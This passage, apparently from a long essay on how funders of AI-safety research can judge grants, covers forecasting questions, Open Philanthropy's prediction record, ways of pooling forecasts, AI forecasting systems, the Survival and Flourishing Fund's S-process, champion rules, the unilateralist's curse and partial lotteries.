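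Most hopes about a grant are too vague to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of this problem from old forecasting exercises. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored because it doesn't say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check. But a precise forecast can still be hard to score. One forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and the researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

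The case for the lie detector might produce these questions:

| Claim in the proposal | Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The team can deliver | Will it publish results on at least 400 statements by 31 December 2027? | The funder reads the paper |
| The method works | Will the detector beat the best simple method by at least five percentage points on those statements? | A named outside researcher reruns the code |
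| It will keep working as models improve | Will the same method classify at least 70% of statements correctly on a model released in 2028? | The same researcher, by 31 March 2029 |
| Developers want it | Will an AI company report using it in a test before releasing a model, by the end of 2028? | The funder searches the companies' published safety reports |

None of these covers the quality of the work. A funder can forecast quality by naming in advance who will judge it. For example, one Open Philanthropy prediction was that an expert it trusted would call a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Muehlhauser notes that a human judge can make almost any vague forecast precise, though often at a prohibitive cost.

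Making a question precise can also change what it measures. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end colds and other respiratory infections would succeed. He asked an AI forecasting system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system put the chance at 7%, partly because the US doesn't routinely count colds, so a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. The project's chance of halving colds is therefore somewhat higher than 7%.

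*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar problem in a survey of AI experts. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the description of AI progress, but the published text treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even though she thinks there is no chance that a majority will.

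The range of the slider on a forecasting form can affect people's predictions. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) collected 772 predictions about three field experiments from 106 people. When the slider's maximum was one standard deviation, people predicted an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. When the maximum was half a standard deviation, the average was 0.12, although almost nobody had wanted to predict more than that maximum. A funder that compares forecasts between grants should use the same form for all of them.

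### Questions that depend on the grant

The lie-detector team may never start without the money, so the question to forecasters needs a condition: "If we give this team $300,000 by 1 February 2027, will it publish by the end of the year?" If the funder rejects the proposal, it cancels the question and the forecasts aren't scored.

It is tempting to add a second question about what will happen without the grant, and to treat the difference between the two forecasts as the grant's effect. But that can be badly wrong. Suppose the forecasters can't tell strong teams from weak ones, while the funder will learn more before it decides:

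| Type of team | Share of applicants | Success with grant | Success without grant | Chance of getting the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

The grant raises any team's chance of success by ten percentage points. Four out of five funded teams are strong, so 62% of funded teams succeed, compared with 28% of the rest. A forecaster who gives exactly those probabilities is correct, but only 10 of the 34 points between them come from the grant. The other 24 come from the funder's skill at picking teams. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts.

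One remedy is to show the forecasters everything the funder will know, so that the decision reveals nothing new about the team. Another is to award some of the grants by lottery and ask how likely a team is to succeed if it wins the draw and if it loses. In the example, 50% of the winning teams and 40% of the losing teams would succeed, which gives the correct difference of ten percentage points. The funder can also ask people directly how much difference the grant would make, but it can't score their answers for any single grant because it never sees what happens both with and without the money.

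### Open Philanthropy's record

By March 2022 Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants in all its areas, including AI, farm animal welfare and vaccines. Of the 1,345 that had come due, grantmakers had marked 382 as true, 361 as false and 115 as not assessed. The other 487 were overdue for scoring.

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's forecasts averaged 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

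The score has three parts:

**Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error**

- Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. Here 51% did, so it is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25.
- Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. To calculate it, Prieto's method groups similar forecasts together and measures how much the groups differ in how often their events happened. It was 0.037, out of a possible 0.25.
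- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The other figures imply that it was about 0.004.

So the sum is 0.25 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217. The calibration is good, since an error of 0.004 means that stated probabilities were typically off by about six percentage points. The resolution of 0.037 is modest. The grantmakers would have achieved the same resolution by sorting their predictions into two equal groups, with 70% of one group coming true and 32% of the other.

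Even this much resolution doesn't show that the grantmakers could tell good grants from bad. Suppose a forecaster predicts for every grant whether the team will publish, which 70% of teams do, and whether a company will adopt the results, which happens 30% of the time. If she answers 70% and 30% every time without reading the proposals, her resolution is 0.04 and her Brier score is 0.21. Both are slightly better than Open Philanthropy's, though she has no idea which grants are better. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers certainly knew more than that, but some of their resolution must have come from knowing that some kinds of event are more likely than others. To measure how well forecasters can tell good grants from bad, a funder has to ask the same question about many grants and check whether those with higher forecasts did better.

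The grantmakers' main weakness was overconfidence. When they were more than 90% sure that something would happen, it happened only slightly more than half the time. They made eight such predictions, so "slightly more than half" presumably means five. If each event had a 90% chance of happening, the probability of five or fewer happening would be less than 4%. This is decent evidence that the grantmakers were overconfident, but eight predictions are too few to estimate well by how much.

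A reader of the version that Open Philanthropy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that several of the other groups showed overconfidence too. For instance, events that grantmakers had given a 6% chance on average happened 12% of the time. In a reply, someone fitted a straight line to all ten groups and got a slope between 0.77 and 1.00, where 1 would mean no overconfidence. If the slope is in the middle of that range, a grantmaker who feels 95% sure should say about 90%.

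All these figures need serious caution because the grantmakers chose their own questions and usually judged the results themselves. They may have picked easy events or judged ambiguous results in their own favour. Sometimes they could influence the outcome, as when they predicted that "we will want to renew" a grant. The overdue predictions were mostly about grants that might come up for renewal, so leaving them out could bias the results in either direction.

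However, they made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and might have done better with more time. Prieto doubted that the extra accuracy would be worth the effort. He found no sign that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, but suspected that people avoid long-range questions that look hopeless. Only 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead.

### Averaging forecasts

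People who forecast the same grant should write down their probabilities before they talk, just as reviewers should rate separately, but they can still learn from each other afterwards. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed during the Cold War, people give anonymous estimates, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own estimates. The three-round survey of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues worked roughly this way. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts a discussion between two rounds of private estimates, much as Sempere did when his participants compared grants. People use the discussion to share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question differently. They don't have to agree, and the organiser averages their second estimates.

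Suppose three people give the lie-detector team a 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 chance of publishing on time. The mean forecast is 0.73. If the team does publish on time, the three squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.087, while the squared error of the mean forecast is 0.071. Whether or not the event happens, the squared error of the mean forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the difference equals the variance of the forecasts. The mean can still do worse than the best forecaster, as it does here against the person who said 0.9.

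Pooling forecasts can make them much more accurate. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on the risks and others superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the median forecast was more accurate than individuals' forecasts by about one standard deviation.

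A funder doesn't need a large number of forecasters. DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that 15 to 30 should be enough for projects like theirs, although they were aiming for a precise average and didn't yet know whether it was accurate. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that accuracy on these questions was unrelated to the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

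### Giving better forecasters more weight

Some people are much better at forecasting than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. So it seems wasteful to give everyone's forecasts the same weight.

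The best-known way of setting the weights is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for assessing technological risks. Experts first answer "seed" questions to which the analyst knows the answers, giving a low, middle and high estimate for each. The true answer should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time and above the high estimate equally often. Each expert gets one score for how well their estimates fit this pattern and another for how narrow their ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose estimates fit the pattern too poorly get no weight.

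Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that much of the evidence for the model came from testing the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. When he held some questions back, the model's advantage over equal weights was no longer clear. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the questions in 33 newer studies and found that the model beat equal weights in 26 of them on a measure that combines the two scores. It did better because its ranges were much narrower, but its estimates fitted the expected pattern less well than the equally weighted ones, so a funder that mainly fears overconfidence might still prefer equal weights.

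A funder could write seed questions about its own record, such as how many of its last 20 technical grants led to a paper within two years. Grantmakers' answers would show which of them know how often teams deliver. But that skill may have little to do with predicting which results companies will use, and few seed questions about adoption have answers yet.

A simpler approach is to drop the weakest forecasters and average the rest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. A funder has to pick its best forecasters by their scores on earlier questions, because picking and evaluating them on the same questions would partly reward luck.

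### Extremising

A funder can average odds instead of probabilities. Forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 9. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the cube root of their product (31.5), is 3.16, or a probability of 0.76. This method gives extreme forecasts more influence. If the third person had said 0.99, the mean probability would have risen only to 0.76, but the geometric mean of the odds would have given 0.88. A single forecast of exactly 0 or 1 determines the result whatever the other forecasts are, so the funder has to forbid those values.

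Extremising pushes the pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, odds of 3.16 become 5.61, and the forecast rises from 76% to 85%.

Extremising the pooled forecast can make sense because each forecaster may know something that the others don't. Suppose half of similar teams publish on time. One forecaster has phoned a referee, another has read the team's code, and the third worked with the leader years ago. If these are three separate pieces of evidence, the funder should multiply the forecasters' odds to get 31.5, or a probability of 0.97. That is the same as extremising by a power of three. If the forecasters have all read only the proposal, they share one piece of evidence, and the pooled forecast should stay at 0.76. A power of 1.5 is appropriate if their evidence overlaps a lot but not completely.

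Extremising makes the pooled forecast worse when the forecasters share more evidence than the funder assumes. This is likely after a good discussion, because everyone's second estimate already includes what the others knew. It also makes the forecast worse when the forecasters are already overconfident, as Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were when they were more than 90% sure. In the example, extremising improves the expected Brier score only if events like this one happen more than about 80% of the time.

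Extremising can even push the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose companies adopt 20% of detection methods, and three people with separate evidence in favour of a particular method each give it a 40% chance of adoption. Because their evidence is separate, the pooled forecast should be higher than 40%. But ordinary extremising, which here raises the odds to the power of 1.5, moves the forecast away from 50%, down to 35%. Applying the same power to the odds relative to the 20% base rate gives 52%. Funders should therefore start from the base rate, and should not extremise until their own past questions show that it helps.

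### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 70 cents, traders collectively think the event has roughly a 70% chance. People who bet more have more influence on the price, and anyone with new information has a reason to trade on it quickly.

Markets on individual grants would have several problems. Few people know or care whether a three-person team will publish on time, and the team itself, which knows most, could bet against meeting the deadline and then miss it deliberately. Conditional markets are also awkward to run because the organiser has to refund everyone if the condition isn't met. And if the funder uses the price to decide who gets the money, the price has the same flaw as any other conditional forecast, because it partly reflects what traders expect the funder to find out. For a $300,000 grant,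 five private estimates are much cheaper and probably nearly as good.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

Superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament both tended to underestimate AI progress. Across four questions, three about benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and AI experts gave 24.6%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

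Forecasts in a later survey were similarly too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Forecasters don't always underestimate progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking ability. Some forecasters who missed on Cybench had argued that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. In the Metaculus forecasts that Prieto analysed in 2023, people underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing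 power and in the number of papers. The 2022 tournament's forecasters were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

If forecasters expect AI to improve more slowly than it does, they will all overestimate how long the lie-detector team has to finish before its method must work on a much more capable model. Adding more forecasters would only make the funder surer of the wrong date. Extremising would make the error larger, turning the superforecasters' 9.7% into 3.4%. Weighting forecasters by overall accuracy wouldn't have helped much either, because although experts did better on AI, superforecasters and experts in the relevant subjects were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions that had answers by then.

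A better remedy is to add a simple extension of the current trend to the pool as one more forecast, since it doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. In the tournament, individuals failed to beat such an extension, and even the median forecast didn't clearly beat it. A funder could also ask for a second forecast that assumes AI progresses twice as fast as expected, and see whether the grant still looks worthwhile.

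A funder should look at the range of forecasts as well as the average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports on the panel behind the programming forecast, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median doesn't show the disagreement, which may be the most useful thing to ask the experts about.

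### AI systems as forecasters

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. In Wilson's comparison, the professionals' lead over the ten best bots could have been due to chance, though four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

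There are good reasons for caution about ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of the questions resolved so far have short time horizons. In *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous critic calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price that the benchmark supplied with its market questions. Nobody runs a market on whether the lie-detector team will publish, so a system that relies on market prices would do worse on grants. AI systems were also significantly worse at conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared.

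Predicting the results of research is closer to what a funder needs. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI systems descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers published before its cut-off date. The trained model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while untrained models did no better than guessing.

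They also compared the system with 25 language-processing researchers on 45 pairs. Five researchers working in the relevant area judged each pair. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 64.4% for the system. Even a group of the best researchers on each topic, chosen with hindsight, got only 60%. The system's lead over the majority was 29 correct answers to 22, so it could easily be luck.

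The most relevant test used 33 comparisons, each between an existing method and one of the ideas that Si and colleagues had recruited researchers to carry out. The results were not online, where a model might have seen them. The system was right in 21 of the 33 comparisons (63.6%), which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from slightly worse than guessing to nearly 80%.

Later work has produced mixed results:

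- Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on a similar task. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But they left out pairs with nearly equal results, and a funder's hardest choices are usually between proposals that look about equally good.
- Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79.2% of the time, but was right only 49.1% of the time about whether an advance would happen. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. It also expected advances 9.5 months too late on average.
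- Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, set AI research agents 500 tasks about where AI research was heading. The agents sometimes cited the right evidence and still predicted the wrong direction.

The 49.1% may be less damning than it looks, because the questions may have depended on details too fine for anyone to predict. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% even on advances from before its training cut-off, which it could have read about. Many questions were about whether a slightly altered version of a real finding would come true.

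The evidence supports using a trained model as one more forecaster for narrow technical questions, such as whether the lie detector will beat a simpler method. It gives much less support for asking a model which agenda to fund. Before relying on a model, a funder should record its forecasts for new grants and wait for the results. Testing it on old grants is quicker but unreliable, because information about the answers often leaks into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this leakage as a reason to distrust claims based on past questions.

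### Questions that resolve and questions that matter

The grantmaker estimated the lie detector's value by multiplying four numbers. The funder can check only one of them within a year or two, the chance that the detector works on today's models. The funder may have to wait a decade to learn whether the detector works on much more advanced models and whether a leading developer relies on it, and will never observe the reduction in risk.

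Even a perfect forecast of whether the detector will work on today's models would make little difference. The grantmaker gave it a 40% chance of working on them, so knowing that it would work would multiply her estimate of its value by 2.5. But colleagues could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten about its chance of working on much more advanced models, and by more than that about how much it would reduce risk.

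A funder also can't settle those disagreements by trusting whoever has the best record on short-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that have since been answered was essentially unrelated to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Muehlhauser looked at past exercises in forecasting ten or more years ahead and could learn little from them, partly because hardly any forecasters had stated their predictions precisely or said how confident they were.

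A funder can choose short-term questions that bear on the long-term ones. She will learn more about whether a method will work on much more advanced systems by asking whether it still works on a model released in 2028 than by asking whether the team publishes on time, which is almost irrelevant. Suppose she thinks the method has a 90% chance of passing the 2028 test if it will eventually work on much more advanced systems, and a 40% chance if it won't. A pass should then raise her estimate of the chance that it will from 10% to 20%, and a failure should cut it to about 2%. The 90% and 40% are still her own judgements, and no forecasting record can yet show whether she is good at making them.

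## Turning scores into grants: averages, champions and lotteries

Judges often disagree about a proposal, even when they rate it or forecast its results carefully, so a funder needs a rule for turning their opinions into grants. The funder can average the scores and fund every proposal above a threshold. It can let each judge direct part of the budget, so that a proposal needs only one enthusiastic backer, or champion. When the scores are too close to separate the proposals, it can choose among them by lottery.

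### Averaging at the Long-Term Future Fund

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* described how the fund averaged scores. One manager, the principal investigator, assessed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold.

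The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, then rose to 2.9 because donations had fallen while the number and quality of applications had risen. The managers estimated that $5 million for the next six months would let them return to 2.5.

Raising the threshold also gave sceptics more power. If the investigator gave a proposal a 5 and one colleague also scored it, the colleague's score had to be above −1 for the average to pass the old threshold of 2.0, but above 0.8 to pass the new threshold of 2.9. Because scoring was optional, the result could depend on which managers took an interest. A funder can prevent this by deciding in advance who will score each proposal.

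The managers mostly used scores to show whether an application should pass, so scores far from the threshold were imprecise. The average therefore worked somewhat like a vote. A manager who thought a project was a hundred times better than a typical grant could give it at most a 5. But the scale went below zero, so managers could count possible harm against a project.

The fund is closing, so it no longer needs a threshold. According to *Closing the LTFF*, some of its managers plan to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, which uses the champion rule of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

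### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its champion rule the S-process. The S stands for simulation, because an app shows the judges what grants their current opinions would produce. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the process, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally requires an application to win a small, quick "speculation grant" before SFF's evaluators, the Recommenders, consider it. Trusted people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser approve these grants. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

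The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the main process, which has five parts:

1. Each Recommender enters a marginal value function for each application. This is a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. The first $50,000 might pay for a crucial salary, while the tenth $50,000 might do very little.
2. An algorithm gives the Recommenders turns at allocating money. On each turn, some money goes to the application where that Recommender thinks the next dollar would do most good.
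3. The Recommenders look at the simulated grants, discuss them and revise their curves. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like.
4. The funder enters similar curves for the Recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
5. The Recommenders' curves become final at the end of the last meeting, and the funder can then adjust the grants.

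The funder can also ignore the process. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, but Tallinn had already decided to give the group $1 million.

Tallinn's opinion of the Recommenders also matters a great deal. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had separate tracks for projects on freedom and on fairness, with three Recommenders each. It had expected each track's Recommenders to direct $2–4 million. The freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million, about 41% of the total, and the fairness Recommenders directed $1.8 million.

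Recommenders who give different amounts don't necessarily disagree about an organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, got $1,561,000 from the freedom Recommenders and $46,000 from the six in the main track. The main-track Recommenders may have thought poorly of it, or they may have admired it but spent their money elsewhere because others were already funding it.

The 2025 round also included a simulated Recommender, which directed $3.58 million using the average of everyone's curves. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research organisation FAR AI, and the twelve human Recommenders accounted for the other $243,000. Including a simulated Recommender of this kind can greatly help an organisation that many people value but few rank first.

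The curves remain useful after the round ends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used them to simulate how it would have divided extra money. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 of an extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of an extra $15 million. A list of average scores would show other donors which proposal ranked next, but not how much to give it.

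### The same scores under both rules

Suppose four judges score three proposals from −5 to +5. Anna and Bilal love the lie detector, while Chen and Dina think it would do slightly more harm than good. Each team wants $300,000. The funder has $600,000, so under the champion rule each judge directs $150,000.

| Proposal | Anna, Bilal, Chen, Dina | Average | Averaging | Champions, steady value | Champions, falling value |
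|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 5, 5, −1, −1 | 2.0 | $0 | $300,000 | $223,000 |
| Replication | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | $300,000 | $0 | $172,000 |
| Study of hiding | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3.0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $204,000 |

The lie detector proposal loses under averaging, and its average score of 2.0 wouldn't have exceeded even the Long-Term Future Fund's lowest threshold.

The "steady value" column shows what happens if every dollar up to $300,000 is equally useful. Anna and Bilal spend everything on the lie detector, and Chen and Dina spend everything on the study of hiding. Nobody funds the replication, although it is the only proposal that all four judges score at 3 or more.

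The last column is closer to the S-process. It assumes that the value of an extra dollar starts at the judge's score and falls in a straight line to zero at $300,000. Anna starts with the lie detector, but once it has received about half of what its team wants, she prefers to give some of her money to the replication. All three teams get something, and the lie detector still gets the most. The funder would have to check that a team can do anything useful with $172,000.

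Chen's and Dina's objections don't affect either champion result. If they both lowered their scores for the lie detector from −1 to −5, its average would drop from 2 to 0, but it would receive the same amount under the champion rule.

### What it was like to be a Recommender

One of the six Recommenders in SFF's late-2021 round, which allocated $9.6 million, later published a long account of it. He praised the other Recommenders for sharing what they knew and for not gaming the system. He also liked having to state concretely how much good different amounts of money would do. Conflicts of interest did less damage than they would under a vote, because if a conflict kept one Recommender from funding an organisation, the others still could.

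But he found that the round didn't work much like a search for outstanding projects. There was more money than the Recommenders could easily spend, so an application mostly had to convince one of them that funding it was better than doing nothing. This favoured safe, familiar plans from people the Recommenders already knew over strange ones that would probably fail.

The curves also rewarded teams for asking for more. Recommenders described each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape in between, which was a straight line by default. Suppose the algorithm stops funding a team when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. A team that claims it could use $200,000 will get $100,000, but one that claims it could use $400,000 will get $200,000.

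The Recommenders' numbers mostly showed which projects they preferred, not how much better they thought those projects were. In his view, honest estimates should have differed by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered differences that large.

Recommenders could also game the process. One who expected a colleague to pay for a shared favourite could pretend to be less keen on it and save money for something else. He thought everyone had resisted the temptation, but a funder can't always count on that.

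His most serious worry was that the process could fund harmful projects, because it barely distinguished between a Recommender who thought a project was unimpressive and one who thought it was terrible. He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values that their colleagues could see, and paying first for projects that most Recommenders would fund if they were deciding alone. SFF's simulated average Recommender serves a similar purpose, though it directed only about a tenth of the money in 2025.

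Usually only one person investigated an organisation, and for no more than a few hours, even though some grants were worth more than $1 million. He wanted assistants to research every applicant before the Recommenders started. Without that research, an organisation's champion may be the only person who has looked at it closely, and the others may have no basis for objecting.

### The case for champions

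The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) describes its approach as hits-based giving. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving* that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good a philanthropist does, so it can be right to fund a project that is more than 90% likely to fail. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for most of the early development of the contraceptive pill.

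Karnofsky's argument supports taking risks, but it doesn't by itself support letting one judge decide. If six judges are equally well informed and make independent errors, their average score is a better guide than any one judge's score, including for spotting possible hits.

Champions make more sense when the judges know different things. Suppose one of six judges is a specialist who sees that a proposal solves a problem others have missed, and she gives it a 5. The other five don't understand it and each give it a 1. The average is 1.67, below every threshold the Long-Term Future Fund reported using, but a champion rule would fund the proposal. The rule would also fund it if the 5 came from a judge outside their field who was charmed by the team's leader, so the funder should ask what the champion knows that the others don't.

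A champion rule is also more useful for a funder that is one of several, because a project that everybody quite likes can probably find money elsewhere, while one that most people dismiss may have only one chance of funding. This argument is weaker for a funder as dominant as Coefficient Giving.

Some venture capital firms use both rules. In a 2021 working paper, Andrey Malenko and colleagues reported that many leading firms let a single partner push through a small early investment, but require broader agreement for larger, later ones. Experienced investors do this when a few successes bring most of the returns, but that doesn't show they would earn less with a different rule.

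The main objection to champions is that the most enthusiastic judge may be the most mistaken. If six judges are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be too high by 1.27 times the standard deviation of one judge's errors. This is the optimizer's curse again, with judges in place of research areas. SFF generally doesn't track what organisations do after receiving a grant, so it has little opportunity to learn which judges' enthusiasm is worth following.

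### The unilateralist's curse

When a champion backs a bad project, the funder usually loses only the grant money, but some projects can harm other people. A team might publish a technique that helps attackers more than defenders, or a careless campaign might turn politicians against regulation.

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". If several well-meaning people can each take an action on their own, it will happen whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea. In one of their hypothetical cases, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the details is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

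The problem gets worse as more people can act. Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each judge's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. One judge has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project is worthwhile. With six judges, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 65%.

Giving everyone a veto leads to the opposite mistake, because one judge can then block a useful project. The table shows how often six such judges would let a harmful project go ahead and how often they would let a useful one go ahead.

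| Rule | Harmful project (−1) | Useful project (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 65% | Almost 100% |
| One objector is enough to block it | Almost 0% | 35% |
| Three objectors are needed to block it | 0.7% | 95% |
| The average must be above zero | 0.7% | 99% |

Averaging does best here because the judges are equally well informed. Requiring three objectors does nearly as well, and it preserves the advantage of champions if only negative scores count as objections. The specialist's proposal, with one 5 and five 1s, would then still be funded. These figures all assume that the judges' errors are independent.

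A funder can therefore use champions to judge how good a project might be and the whole group to judge whether it could do harm. The funder should ask Chen and Dina what they meant by scoring the lie detector −1. If they meant that the money would be wasted, Anna and Bilal can reasonably go ahead. If they meant that an AI company would trust the detector and release a dangerous model, all four judges should settle that question before anyone pays.

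SFF lets Recommenders publicly disown a recommendation, but this doesn't stop the grant. In 2025 at least two disowned the $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. Of that amount, $108,000 came from the simulated average Recommender, so a disputed project can still get money when the curves are averaged.

The curse applies between funders as well. A harmful project that five funders reject can still get funded if a sixth misjudges it. Before funding something that others have turned down, a grantmaker should find out why, since the others may have lacked money or spotted a danger.

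### Drawing lots for near-ties

Judges' scores usually can't separate the proposals closest to the threshold. Suppose three managers score each application, and different managers' scores for the same application have a standard deviation of 2 points. An application averaging 3.3 would pass the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 threshold, and one averaging 2.5 would fail. But the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gap of 0.8 is very weak evidence that the first application is better.

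In a partial lottery, the funder accepts the clearly strong proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation tried this in a fellowship scheme and extended it to its other schemes in 2021. In a 2022 paper, Rachel Heyard and colleagues proposed using a statistical model to choose which proposals enter the draw. The model estimates each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is, allowing for harsh and generous assessors. Proposals enter the draw if their range of plausible ranks includes the point where the money runs out. The size of the middle group therefore depends on how much the assessors disagree, so a committee doesn't have to guess it.

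The British Academy uses chance much more widely. In 2022 it began a trial with its small research grants of up to £10,000. Assessors decide only whether an application is good enough to fund, and the academy draws the winners at random from those that pass. In the early figures, more awards went to researchers from ethnic minorities and the awards were spread across a wider range of universities. The academy extended the trial. Some of the change may have come from different people applying, and the figures don't show whether the research was better or worse.

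Applicants seem to accept lotteries for some types of grant. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for its Explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% of the 126 respondents favoured a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. For other types of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Winners were more supportive than losers, and only 39% of those invited responded.

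### When a lottery beats another review

Whether to pay for another review depends on how much reviewers can still learn and how large the grants are. Suppose 40 proposals are nearly tied and the funder can afford 20. Suppose also that one more review of each would produce scores that correlate with results at 0.1, about what Fang and colleagues found among well-scored NIH grants. Funding the 20 with the highest scores would give results averaging 0.08 standard deviations better than a lottery. If results average 20 points with a standard deviation of 30, as in the earlier example, this raises the average to 22.4, a 12% gain.

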